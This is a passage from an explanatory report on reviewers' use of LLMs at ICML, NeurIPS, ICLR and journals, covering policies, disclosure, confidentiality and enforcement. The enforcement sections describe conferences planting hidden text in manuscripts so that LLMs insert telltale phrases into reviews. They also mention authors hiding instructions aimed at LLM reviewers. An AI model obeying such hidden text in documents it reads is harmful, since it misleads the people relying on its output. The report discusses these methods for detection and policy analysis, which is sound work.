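ICML's organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), argue in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* that rule-breaking alone can't explain the near-zero effects, because the detector found a clear gap in LLM use between the policies. The policies did change what reviewers did, but with a gap of only 15 to 22 points, a comparison between them would miss most of any effect LLM use has. The detector also responds to polished text, so the gap in querying could be larger or smaller than the gap it measured.

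Even if every reviewer had followed the rules, average scores could still hide errors. Missed flaws tend to raise scores and false criticisms tend to lower them, so the two can cancel out. Suppose that wrong answers cause a conference to reject 20 good papers out of every 1,000 and accept 20 flawed ones in their place. The acceptance rate stays the same, but 40 decisions are wrong. Kim and colleagues also found no significant difference in the full spread of scores, which makes a large increase in extreme scores unlikely but doesn't rule out flawed papers being accepted in place of good ones.

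To find errors like these, researchers would have to check whether the reviews' statements were true. The experiment relied instead on area chairs' ratings, which may partly reflect length. Adjusting for length halved the small advantage of the reviews under Policy B, from 0.08 to 0.04. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

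Both policies also required reviewers to read the main body of the paper. If most reviewers did, the experiment tested an LLM as an addition to reading and can't show what happens when a reviewer queries a manuscript instead of reading it.

The null result still makes it unlikely that allowing limited LLM use shifts scores or acceptance rates much in either direction at a conference where many reviewers already used LLMs. It also casts some doubt on the idea that LLM use caused the leniency that Sharma and colleagues observed, although the two studies covered different years, models and kinds of use.

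### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 tests querying more directly. NeurIPS built its own LLM interface into OpenReview, the website where reviewers submit their reports. For each paper, a participating reviewer is randomly assigned to one of three conditions:

- The reviewer works without the LLM.
- The reviewer can talk to the LLM freely, with minimal guidance.
- The reviewer can talk to the LLM with more structured guidance on how to use it.

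Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The system logs everything reviewers type, all LLM replies, the final reviews and the survey responses, and replaces all identities with random codes. NeurIPS does not seem to have published any results as of early December 2026.

The logs could fill the largest gap in the evidence. Researchers could check each answer a reviewer received against the manuscript and see whether any wrong answers appeared in the review. If they could also link the reviews to the discussions and decisions, they could see whether the authors corrected the mistakes and whether the corrections affected the decision. The ICML experiment had no such record because its reviewers used whatever chatbot they liked.

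The conditions vary by paper, so the same person may review one paper with the LLM and another without it. That would allow a comparison that doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI, though habits from one paper may carry over to the next. Comparing the free and structured conditions should also show whether guidance changes what reviewers ask.

The experiment also has weaknesses. It includes only reviewers and authors who agree to take part, and reviewers who know that the conference is logging every question may check the answers more carefully than usual. The design doesn't prevent reviewers in the unassisted condition from opening ChatGPT in another window, which would shrink the differences between conditions, as rule-breaking did at ICML. The planned assessments come from area chairs, who can judge whether a review seems thorough but may not notice a flaw it omits. To measure missed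 flaws, the researchers would need papers with known errors or a separate expert check of each manuscript.

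## What do journals, conferences and funders allow, and what must be disclosed?

Under the handbook for its 2026 main track, NeurIPS lets reviewers use an LLM only on papers where it specifically allows one, and only through the tool it supplies. This restriction means NeurIPS can log what reviewers in its experiment ask. ICML lets reviewers upload a whole manuscript to any chatbot that meets its privacy conditions, while Elsevier forbids them to paste any part of a manuscript into a chatbot. Most rules focus on AI-written reviews, so a reviewer who only wants to ask a question may have to guess whether that is allowed.

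### The rules compared

ICML's Policy B covered part of the 2026 conference and covers all of the 2027 one. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited use of AI tools to help people write for its 2027 conference. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains to reviewers the updated policies of Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) sets out the expanded rules of PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints. The Frontiers rules come from its *AIRA Review Guide*.

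| Venue | Give the manuscript to an LLM? | Ask it questions? | Ask for a summary or judgement? | Read the whole paper? | Disclose what, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (Policy B) | Yes, if the tool meets privacy conditions | Yes, to clarify the paper or its background | No | The whole body, but not the appendices | Not stated |
| ICLR 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | Reviewers must write their own assessment | Not stated | AI use, the original text and the reviewer's inputs, to the chairs |
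| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Only the conference's tool, on some papers | Yes, with that tool | Not stated | Supplementary material is optional | The conference logs every exchange |
| Frontiers | Only the publisher's tool | Yes, any question | Summaries and gaps, but not conclusions | Yes, with figures and tables | Use of the tool, in the review questionnaire |
| Elsevier | No, not even part of it | Only general background | No | Not stated | The tool and its purpose, in the report |
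| PREreview | Not to obtain a complete review | Not stated | Partial help, if declared | Not stated | AI use, to every reader of the review |

"Not stated" means the venue's AI rules for reviewers don't cover the point, though its general rules on confidentiality or conduct may. The gaps matter most for ICLR, whose policy doesn't make clear whether reviewers may upload the paper.

Funders' peer review rules cover grant applications, so they are only indirectly relevant to manuscripts. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. It treated uploading an application to an online AI tool as a breach of confidentiality.

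Rules also change from one year to the next. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, 2025) told its 2026 reviewers not to write reviews with LLMs or upload submissions, or even fragments of their text, to third-party websites. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) promise clearer boundaries for AI assistance in reviewing. They have already relaxed the rule for authors and now allow them to generate text with AI if they disclose it. At PLOS, Routledge (2026) announced further changes on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

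### Where ICML draws the line

ICML's Policy B is unusual in sorting questions by type. Reviewers may use an LLM to clarify points in a submission, explain background concepts, look for related work and polish a finished review. They may not ask it to summarise the paper, assess its quality or significance, identify strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors.

The LLM must be "privacy-compliant", meaning that its provider doesn't train models on users' data and limits how long it keeps that data. A university's enterprise subscription, a personal account with training switched off, and a model running on the reviewer's own machine all qualify. ICML acknowledges this definition is an oversimplification.

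ICML also suggests an order of work. The reviewer reads the paper, asking the LLM about difficult mathematics or connections to earlier research while reading. The reviewer then works without the LLM to write a summary, list strengths and weaknesses, reach a judgement with three main reasons, and draft questions for the authors. The reviewer uses the LLM again only to polish the result. A wrong answer could still distort the reviewer's understanding of a passage, but the reviewer would have that passage open.

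Applied to the invented walking trial, the policy works like this:

| Question | Under Policy B |
|---|---|
| What does "6MWD" stand for? | Allowed |
| How much farther did people in the programme walk, across all participants? | Allowed |
| Which earlier trials tested home walking programmes? | Allowed |
| Can you summarise the trial? | Forbidden |
| What are the trial's main weaknesses? | Forbidden |
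| Does any claim in the abstract go beyond the results table? | Unclear |

The last question is about what the manuscript contains, but a useful answer would be a criticism, and Policy B forbids reviewers to delegate "judgement and critique". However, Kim and colleagues classed checking technical correctness as a use that the policy didn't explicitly address. This ambiguity is awkward because such questions are among the better uses of a tool.

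ICML based its rules on who should do the judging, not on what the tools do well. The rules let a reviewer ask an LLM whether the investigators changed the primary outcome, though the answer may be wrong and the reviewer may believe it. They also let a reviewer ask an LLM to identify overlaps with earlier work. That is close to asking whether the paper is new, and the evidence that LLMs can judge novelty is weak.

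Reviewers can easily get around the ban on summaries, even by accident. A reviewer who asks what the investigators tested, on whom, and what they found has a summary after three permitted questions. Policy B therefore rules out querying instead of reading mostly through its requirement that reviewers read the body of the paper.

### The surveys behind the ICML rules

ICML based the two policies on two anonymous surveys of people who had reviewed for its 2025 conference (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The first went to 1,100 reviewers, of whom 150 replied. It offered a choice between a permissive policy and a conservative one that still allowed some LLM use. Several respondents asked why a complete ban wasn't an option, so the organisers sent a second survey to 500 other reviewers and received 74 replies.

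In the second survey, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban when they imagined themselves as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required a ban for their own papers. With 74 replies, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, so the ban's lead among reviewers could easily be chance.

The organisers decided that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community. They also required any reviewer who was an author on a Policy A paper to be willing to review under Policy A. Otherwise, authors could have demanded LLM-free reviews while using LLMs to review other people's papers.

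The surveys also shaped the details of Policy B. About 70% of respondents were likely to use an LLM to polish their writing, and a ban on this would have hampered about 40%, who might have stopped reviewing. The other leading uses were explaining concepts and searching for related work, and the organisers allowed all three. Summarising was the next most common use, but they forbade it because they wanted reviewers to keep assessing papers themselves.

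Authors and reviewers were more permissive with real papers than the surveys suggested. Authors required Policy A for 29.4% of main-track papers, rather than the half suggested by the surveys, and only 16.2% of reviewers preferred it. Survey respondents may have had unusually strong views. Co-authors also had to agree on one choice per paper, and opinions may have changed in the months between the surveys and these choices.

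For 2027, ICML has dropped the choice and applies Policy B to every paper. Agarwal and colleagues justify this with their survey after the 2026 conference, in which both LLM users and non-users broadly supported allowing LLMs for at least some tasks. Support was strongest for tasks such as polishing a review and weaker for those that need judgement, such as assessing a paper's strengths. Respondents were asked to assume full compliance, but more than a third of Policy B reviewers in the same survey had broken the policy, so support for Policy B as people actually follow it could be lower.

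The change also gives up one of ICML's original goals, respecting authors who don't want their papers fed to LLMs. Under a single Policy B, these authors are protected only if their reviewers choose not to use an LLM.

In 2026, ICML had a stricter rule for area chairs, banning any use of generative AI in their work. Nearly half of the area chairs who answered the later survey had used it.

### What reviewers have to disclose

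ICLR asks for the most disclosure. Its review form includes a question about AI use, and anyone who generates or edits part of a review with an LLM must also submit their own original assessment and their interactions with the model, including their input from every turn of the conversation. Senior area chairs and program chairs may use this material to check the quality and integrity of reviews, but authors don't see the original assessment. ICLR suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original assessment without using an LLM.

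These requirements suit a reviewer who writes a rough draft and has a chatbot improve it better than one who only queries the manuscript. When there is a rough draft, the chairs can compare the two versions, and ICLR treats a large mismatch as misrepresentation. But a reviewer who asks a chatbot 20 questions and then writes the review unaided hasn't used an LLM to generate or edit any text. The general duty to disclose AI use seems to cover this, but the duty to hand over the conversation may not. If the reviewer does hand it over, the FAQ calls for only the reviewer's inputs, so the chairs would see that someone asked about the walking trial's primary outcome, but not that the tool gave the wrong answer.

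This emphasis on text may come from the rule's origin. ICLR based the disclosure rule for its 2026 conference on its Code of Ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions. An acknowledgement gives credit for help but doesn't show which statements depend on it, and an editor would need to know that to look for errors.

Elsevier's suggested statement has similar limits. In it, the reviewer names the tool, gives the reason for using it, and takes full responsibility for the assessment. Reviewers don't have to disclose spelling and grammar checks. At Frontiers, reviewers who use the publisher's tool must declare it in a questionnaire, but the guidelines don't require them to list their questions or the answers.

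PREreview discloses declared AI use publicly, with an "AI-supported review" label near the top of the review. It also places the review in the public domain and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, a profile listing their work. Reviewers must declare AI use if they asked a model to review any part of a preprint, or used one to review work outside their expertise. They don't have to declare occasional polishing, partly because Sansing worries that readers would be biased against people who don't write in their preferred language. It is unclear whether a lookup question counts as asking a model to review part of a preprint.

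A yes-or-no declaration will also become less informative as more reviewers use LLMs. Nearly all the Policy B reviewers who answered ICML's survey had used one, so an area chair would learn very little if any of them answered "yes".

A declaration would be more useful if the reviewer said what they had read and which claims rest on a tool's answer. For the walking trial, the reviewer could write, "I read the main paper but not the supplement. ChatGPT found no change to the primary outcome, and I did not check this." The editor would then know to open the supplement or ask someone else to. If the reviewer wrote only "I used ChatGPT to understand the methods," the editor would have nothing to check.

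Review forms already contain parts of such a declaration. NeurIPS asks reviewers to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, and the lower three ratings include a statement that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. A similar item could ask how much of the paper the reviewer had read. Frontiers expects reviewers to support their analysis with links or references to the text, which would help an editor check a claim whether or not AI was involved. The main obstacle is the extra work for unpaid reviewers. *Best Practices for preprint peer review services in the use of AI*, a guide for services like PREreview, says its recommendations should not be overly burdensome.

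### Confidentiality, consent and accountability

The usual reason for restricting uploads is confidentiality, since authors submit unpublished work believing that only the people handling it will see it. Hoch notes in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that many journals forbid editors and reviewers to upload submissions. Elsevier warns in its policy for book reviewers, *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the review process*, that an upload may also violate proprietary rights and, if the manuscript contains personal information, privacy.

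Giving a manuscript to an AI tool raises several confidentiality concerns. The company might train a model on the manuscript, or keep a copy that later leaks. Even if neither happens, the reviewer has shown the work to an outside company without permission. A private tool prevents the training and reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't give the reviewer permission to share the work.

Venues differ mainly in how much weight they give to privacy. ICML accepts any tool that meets its privacy conditions. Elsevier wants reviewers to use private tools even for polishing a review, and still forbids them to upload the manuscript. Panda advises reviewers to verify a tool's privacy protections, but few reviewers can easily do this.

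Elsevier lets reviewers use a private tool to improve the language of their report, but they may not share any of the manuscript's text, data, figures or findings with it. Good reports are full of findings, so the rule makes them harder to polish than vague ones. If reviewers of the walking trial write that the overall effect of 6 metres has an interval that includes zero, they apparently have to remove that sentence before giving the tool the report.

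Confidentiality hardly matters for a preprint, because anyone can already read it. PREreview still tells reviewers never to give a model an entire preprint and ask it for a review, partly because the text might end up in training data without the author's consent. The NeurIPS experiment also requires authors' consent, even though the conference controls the tool. The *AIRA Review Guide* guidelines promise to protect authors' intellectual property and privacy but don't mention asking authors for permission.

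Venues also want a person to be accountable for each review. ICML holds reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, whichever tools they use, and Elsevier has its own reviewers state this responsibility in writing. At Frontiers, the handling editor monitors how reviewers use AI and may contact them with concerns. Being responsible gives reviewers a reason to check a tool's answers, though they may still lack the time or expertise to do so.

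### Which rules address accuracy?

Of these reasons, only accountability has much to do with whether an answer is right. A closed tool on the publisher's own servers would satisfy every confidentiality concern but could still miss the change on page 380 of the walking trial's supplement.

Frontiers comes closest to a rule about accuracy. Its reviewers must validate all the tool's responses, verify any references it provides and avoid pasting its text into the review. ICML can discipline a reviewer for hallucinated content, and ICLR can do so for falsehoods or misrepresentations generated by an LLM. NeurIPS warns reviewers who use its tool that authors may have optimised their text to get favourable answers from an LLM.

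Reviewers can be penalized for making a false criticism but not for missing a flaw, because all the penalties concern what a review contains. The rules therefore give reviewers a stronger reason to check a tool's criticisms than its assurances that a manuscript is sound.

Requiring reviewers to read the paper is the main protection against missed flaws, because reading doesn't depend on asking the right question. Frontiers requires reviewers to read the whole manuscript. ICML doesn't require them to read the appendices, and NeurIPS makes supplementary material optional, so a reviewer of the walking trial at either conference could follow every rule and never see page 380.

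None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for the tool. ICML's conditions for an LLM cover only how it handles data, so they would allow a small model that misreads tables but exclude a far more accurate one that trains on users' files.

### Bans, open use and tools supplied by the journal

One argument for a ban is based on trust. FAccT (2026) describes peer review as a dialogue between reviewers and authors, and considers an LLM-written review a breach of an implicit contract. That argument concerns writing, but it extends fairly naturally to a reviewer who has a chatbot read the manuscript. A ban is also simple to apply, because nobody has to decide whether a reviewer is asking the chatbot for clarification or judgement. The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track chose a strict ban for 2026, citing confidentiality and the lack of settled practice.

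The main objection to bans is that many reviewers ignore them, as ICML found with Policy A. These reviewers also have good reason to hide their use of a tool, so the editor cannot learn which answers to check. A ban also prevents honest reviewers from getting help, even if they would have used a tool only to understand an unfamiliar method and then checked the answer.

If reviewers could use AI tools openly and had to disclose it, editors would know about the use and could decide how far to rely on the result. Reviewers could also use the strongest model available. King and Worthington's evidence that AI reviews can outdo those of paid experts weakens the argument that reviewers are better off without such help, although it concerns complete reviews rather than answers to a reviewer's questions.

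Disclosure depends on honesty, though, and can penalise honest reviewers. A PREreview contributor who declares AI use gets a label and no ORCID credit, while one who stays silent avoids the label and keeps the credit unless staff become suspicious. PREreview says the policy isn't meant to be punitive, and the label helps readers, but contributors still have an incentive to stay silent. Keeping disclosures between reviewers and editors, as ICLR largely does, should reduce embarrassment, but it does little for a reviewer who fears that an editor will discount the review.

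If the journal supplies the tool, it can keep manuscripts on its own systems, choose a capable model and record what reviewers ask. Frontiers already does this. Panda quotes Elsevier's head of generative AI policy as saying that the publisher is building AI into its own editorial systems, so its ban on uploads is not a rejection of all AI help. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Frontiers has also argued for replacing "allowed / not allowed" rules with practical guidance. Frontiers offers its own AI tool for reviewers, so it has an interest in this change.

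The biggest risk of a shared tool is that all of a paper's reviewers may get the same wrong answer, and the editor may take their agreement as confirmation. An official tool may also look more trustworthy than a chatbot without being more accurate, and reviewers can't judge its accuracy without a published error rate.

The organisers of CHI 2027 offer a better model of what a venue could disclose about its own tools. Their tools do administrative jobs, such as checking whether a submission is complete and matching papers to reviewers, and don't answer questions about manuscripts. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to explain what each tool does and doesn't do, how they tested it, its known limitations, and where human judgement comes in. They argue that having a "human in the loop" is not enough unless people know what to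 do with the tool's output and what happens when they disagree with it.

A journal could apply the same approach to a question-answering tool by testing the tool on the journal's own published papers and telling reviewers how often it gets sample sizes, table values and unanswerable questions wrong. Reviewers would then know which answers most need checking. The journal would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, since a new version can behave quite differently.

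## Can the rules be enforced?

Most of these rules depend on reviewers' honesty, because an editor sees the finished review but not how the reviewer produced it. At ICML 2026, about 63% of reviewers worked under Policy A, which banned LLMs, and the organisers tried to find out who was breaking it.

### How ICML enforced its ban

The conference organisers hid marks in the manuscripts they distributed, which led LLMs to leave recognisable phrases in any review they wrote. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all the conference's reviews and 1.5% of those under Policy A.

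False accusations were unlikely. Each paper had its own pair of phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, and the check flagged a review only if it contained both. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one coincidental match among the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews. A detector that mislabels one human-written review in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 53 of them. A person also examined every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the phrases and was commenting on them.

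ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers, along with all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of them. The heaviest penalty fell on reciprocal reviewers, the authors whom submitters must nominate to review other people's work. If the check caught a paper's reciprocal reviewer, ICML rejected the paper, which led to 497 rejections, about 2% of all submissions.

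The first version of the announcement linked those papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. A correction on 26 March lowered the number to 398, because the other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose all their papers. According to its *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference also collects the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may give them to other conferences and journals on request.

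The penalties also affected people who had followed the rules. Co-authors had their papers rejected because of one colleague's conduct, and some area chairs had to find replacement reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues warned that reviewers whose papers had been rejected might stop responding.

### What the check could not find

The organisers acknowledged that the check might catch only the most careless uses, such as copying an LLM's output straight into the review. It caught 506 of the about 11,000 reviewers who worked under Policy A. Kim and colleagues left those 506 out of their survey, and 22.5% of the remaining Policy A reviewers who answered admitted using an LLM. If that rate held for everyone who wasn't caught, roughly 2,400 more people broke the ban, and ICML caught about one rule-breaker in six. The share caught is probably lower, because the survey probably understates rule-breaking.

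Reviewers who break the rules by querying a manuscript with an AI tool are especially hard to detect if they write the review in their own words.

| What the reviewer did | Policy A | Policy B | Trace of an LLM in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper, then had an LLM polish the review | Forbidden | Allowed | Often clear |
| Read the paper, asked about one equation, wrote unaided | Forbidden | Allowed | Little or none |
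| Read only the abstract, asked 20 questions, wrote unaided | Forbidden | Forbidden | Little or none |
| Had an LLM write the review | Forbidden | Forbidden | Often clear |

A reviewer who read every page and had a chatbot correct the English in their review is more likely to be caught than one who read only the abstract.

Detectors that classify wording have the same weakness, and they also wrongly flag more reviews. Kim and colleagues describe a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as LLM-written if an LLM had polished them. At a large conference, even a low error rate could lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations. ICML did not use such detectors for enforcement.

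ICLR decided not to act on a detector's result alone, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). It asked authors who suspected an AI-generated review to look for further evidence, such as hallucinations or other false claims. The article questions why authors would report an AI review that favours their paper. They also wouldn't report a flaw that the reviewer missed because of a tool's wrong answer.

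Every reviewer at ICML 2027 will work under Policy B, so a flag for a recognisable phrase wouldn't by itself show that a reviewer had broken a rule. In 2026 the same check flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, and ICML took no action on the flagged reviews.

### Is hidden detection fair?

The organisers' main defence is that reviewers had accepted the rule. They assigned nobody to Policy A who strongly preferred Policy B, and they punished only people who had agreed not to use an LLM. They made no judgement about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. In their view, peer review depends on trust, and ignoring broken agreements would damage it. Some of the people they caught wrote to accept responsibility.

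NeurIPS used a similar method in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots, and several reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who called the method "a trap that presumes bad faith" and argued that a healthy reviewing culture can't treat reviewers as suspects. He would prefer that the community discuss how to use AI rather than prohibit it.

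Auer also nearly penalised innocent authors. When Auer found hidden text in the first of eight assigned papers, Auer assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. Hidden instructions from authors are a real form of misconduct, so the mistake was reasonable, and other reviewers may have made it without discovering the explanation. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was asking reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but it was doing so in replies, which only reach reviewers who contact the committee.

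Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same text in all four papers she was reviewing and in the distributed version of her own. She called the method a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, reported "overwhelming support" for the checks from researchers tired of reviewers who paste in AI-generated text. Shah helped run the checks, and supporters may be more inclined than critics to tell an organiser what they think. But authors have a legitimate interest in getting the kind of review they were promised.

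The defence based on consent is stronger for ICML than for NeurIPS, because most ICML reviewers had a choice of policy. But Kim and colleagues note that 486 reviewers invited by area chairs during the reviewing period had to follow Policy A, though they could presumably have declined the invitation. Auer's complaint about suspicion applies to almost any check on reviewers, including ones they know about. The risk to innocent authors is more specific to hidden text, and organisers could reduce it by telling all reviewers to report such text before judging the paper.

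### Declarations on the review form

An editor can't tell from any of this which of a reviewer's opinions came from a chatbot. The essay *AI's Latest Casualty* argues that peer review breaks down when judgement is no longer traceable. The simplest way to trace it is to ask the reviewer.

Kim and colleagues suggest an "LLM usage form" on which a reviewer might report using several prompts and follow-up questions to help verify whether a particular theorem was correct. Filling it in would take a few minutes and reveal little private information, and the area chair could use it to decide which part of the review to check. However, the form would contain only what the reviewer chose to report, and nobody could easily confirm it.

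Reviewers would probably underreport their AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and over half reported hiding their AI use and presenting its output as their own. The study covered ordinary workplaces, but peer reviewers have similar incentives. The ICML reviewers who admitted breaking Policy A did so anonymously, and fewer would probably admit it on a form that an area chair could link to their name.

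Reviewers may also report inaccurately without meaning to. In the ICML survey, conducted two months after the reviewing period, nearly 10% of those asked were unsure which policy they had worked under, although some may have been reluctant to say. A form completed with the review would reduce forgetting. It should also ask what the reviewer did, not how well they did it. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, reviewers' confidence in their reviews was unrelated to objective measures of quality, such as the absence of false claims. A sincere statement that "I checked the answers carefully" may therefore be weak evidence of a careful check.

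Penalties could make reviewers take the disclosure form more seriously, but they also give reviewers a reason to hide LLM use. Declarations should therefore be more honest under a rule like Policy B than under a ban. ICLR required reviewers to disclose LLM use at its 2026 conference and announced penalties for breaking its policies. Kim and colleagues want conferences to make reviewers comfortable disclosing uses beyond polishing.

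### The reviewer's original notes

Original notes, like the assessment that ICLR requires from reviewers who edit text with an LLM, can show whether a reviewer's opinions changed during editing. But querying usually influences a review before editing starts. If a reviewer asks a chatbot about the walking trial and then writes "no change to the primary outcome" in the notes, the notes will match the review, and neither will show that the statement came from the tool. Notes with page numbers, or with remarks on details later left out of the review, would be better evidence of reading, but they can't show that the reviewer read everything.

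Notes also take more time than a declaration and reveal more. Some reviewers write comments straight into the review form and would have to create notes specially. Others jot down blunt first impressions or doubts about their own understanding, which they may not want a senior colleague to see. If ICML collected notes for all 90,822 main-track reviews and a chair spent five minutes on each, reading them would take more than 7,500 hours, or over four hours per area chair. Reading notes only when there is a specific concern about a review would be more practical.

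### Logs from a tool in the review system

A log could show the editor what the reviewer asked and what the tool answered. If the reviewer asked about the walking trial's primary outcome, the editor could see that the tool had found no change, check that answer against page 380 and correct the review. The editor could also tell whether the reviewer asked the tool to explain "6MWD" or to list the paper's weaknesses, which neither hidden marks nor a yes-or-no declaration can show.

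NeurIPS is already collecting such records in its experiment, and respondents to the ICML survey repeatedly proposed that the conference supply a logged LLM. Once the tool exists, logging takes no extra work from reviewers and doesn't depend on them reporting honestly what they asked.

Enforcing the rules through an approved tool's logs depends on reviewers using only that tool. Kim and colleagues warn that supplying such a tool would not ensure this, and they cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to their employer's approved ones. An empty log could mean that the reviewer read the paper without help or that they asked a different chatbot. An approved tool that works as well as the leading chatbots would reduce the temptation to use others.

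Of these alternatives, logs intrude most on privacy. They can record a reviewer's basic questions, half-formed suspicions about the authors, and gaps in knowledge they would never mention in a report. A reviewer who expects an area chair to read the log may avoid asking a useful question because it sounds ignorant. The NeurIPS experiment replaces identities with random codes, which suits research, but a conference would need to identify reviewers to discipline them. Organisers who want to use logs for enforcement would have to record which reviewer each log belongs to and decide who may read it, for what reason and for how long. They could reasonably open a log only when someone disputes a particular claim in the review, although that would seldom uncover a flaw the reviewer missed.

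### Rules that few people enforce

A rule can change behaviour even when people who break it are unlikely to be caught. Of the 609 ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy, the most common reason. Some of them might have avoided LLMs anyway, since many also had other concerns.

Some respondents to the ICML survey complained that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and preferred to allow broad use and judge the quality of the reviews. Others argued that any permitted use would gradually expand and that only a complete ban was defensible. Of the 723 respondents who answered a question about what they would prefer if reviewers did not fully comply, only 29 said their preferred policy would change, 315 said it would not, and the rest did not make this clear.

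After the conference, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that rules about particular uses of LLMs are hard to enforce, and that conferences may do better to build norms, give guidance and improve the incentives for reviewing. They recommend giving examples of acceptable and prohibited uses. For instance, Policy B leaves unclear whether reviewers may ask an LLM if the abstract claims more than the results table supports, and ICML could tell them.

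Examples won't help reviewers who understand the rule but break it because they are short of time. The survey's respondents most often recommended giving each reviewer fewer papers and matching papers more closely to reviewers' expertise. With better matching, fewer reviewers would also rely on a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar field.
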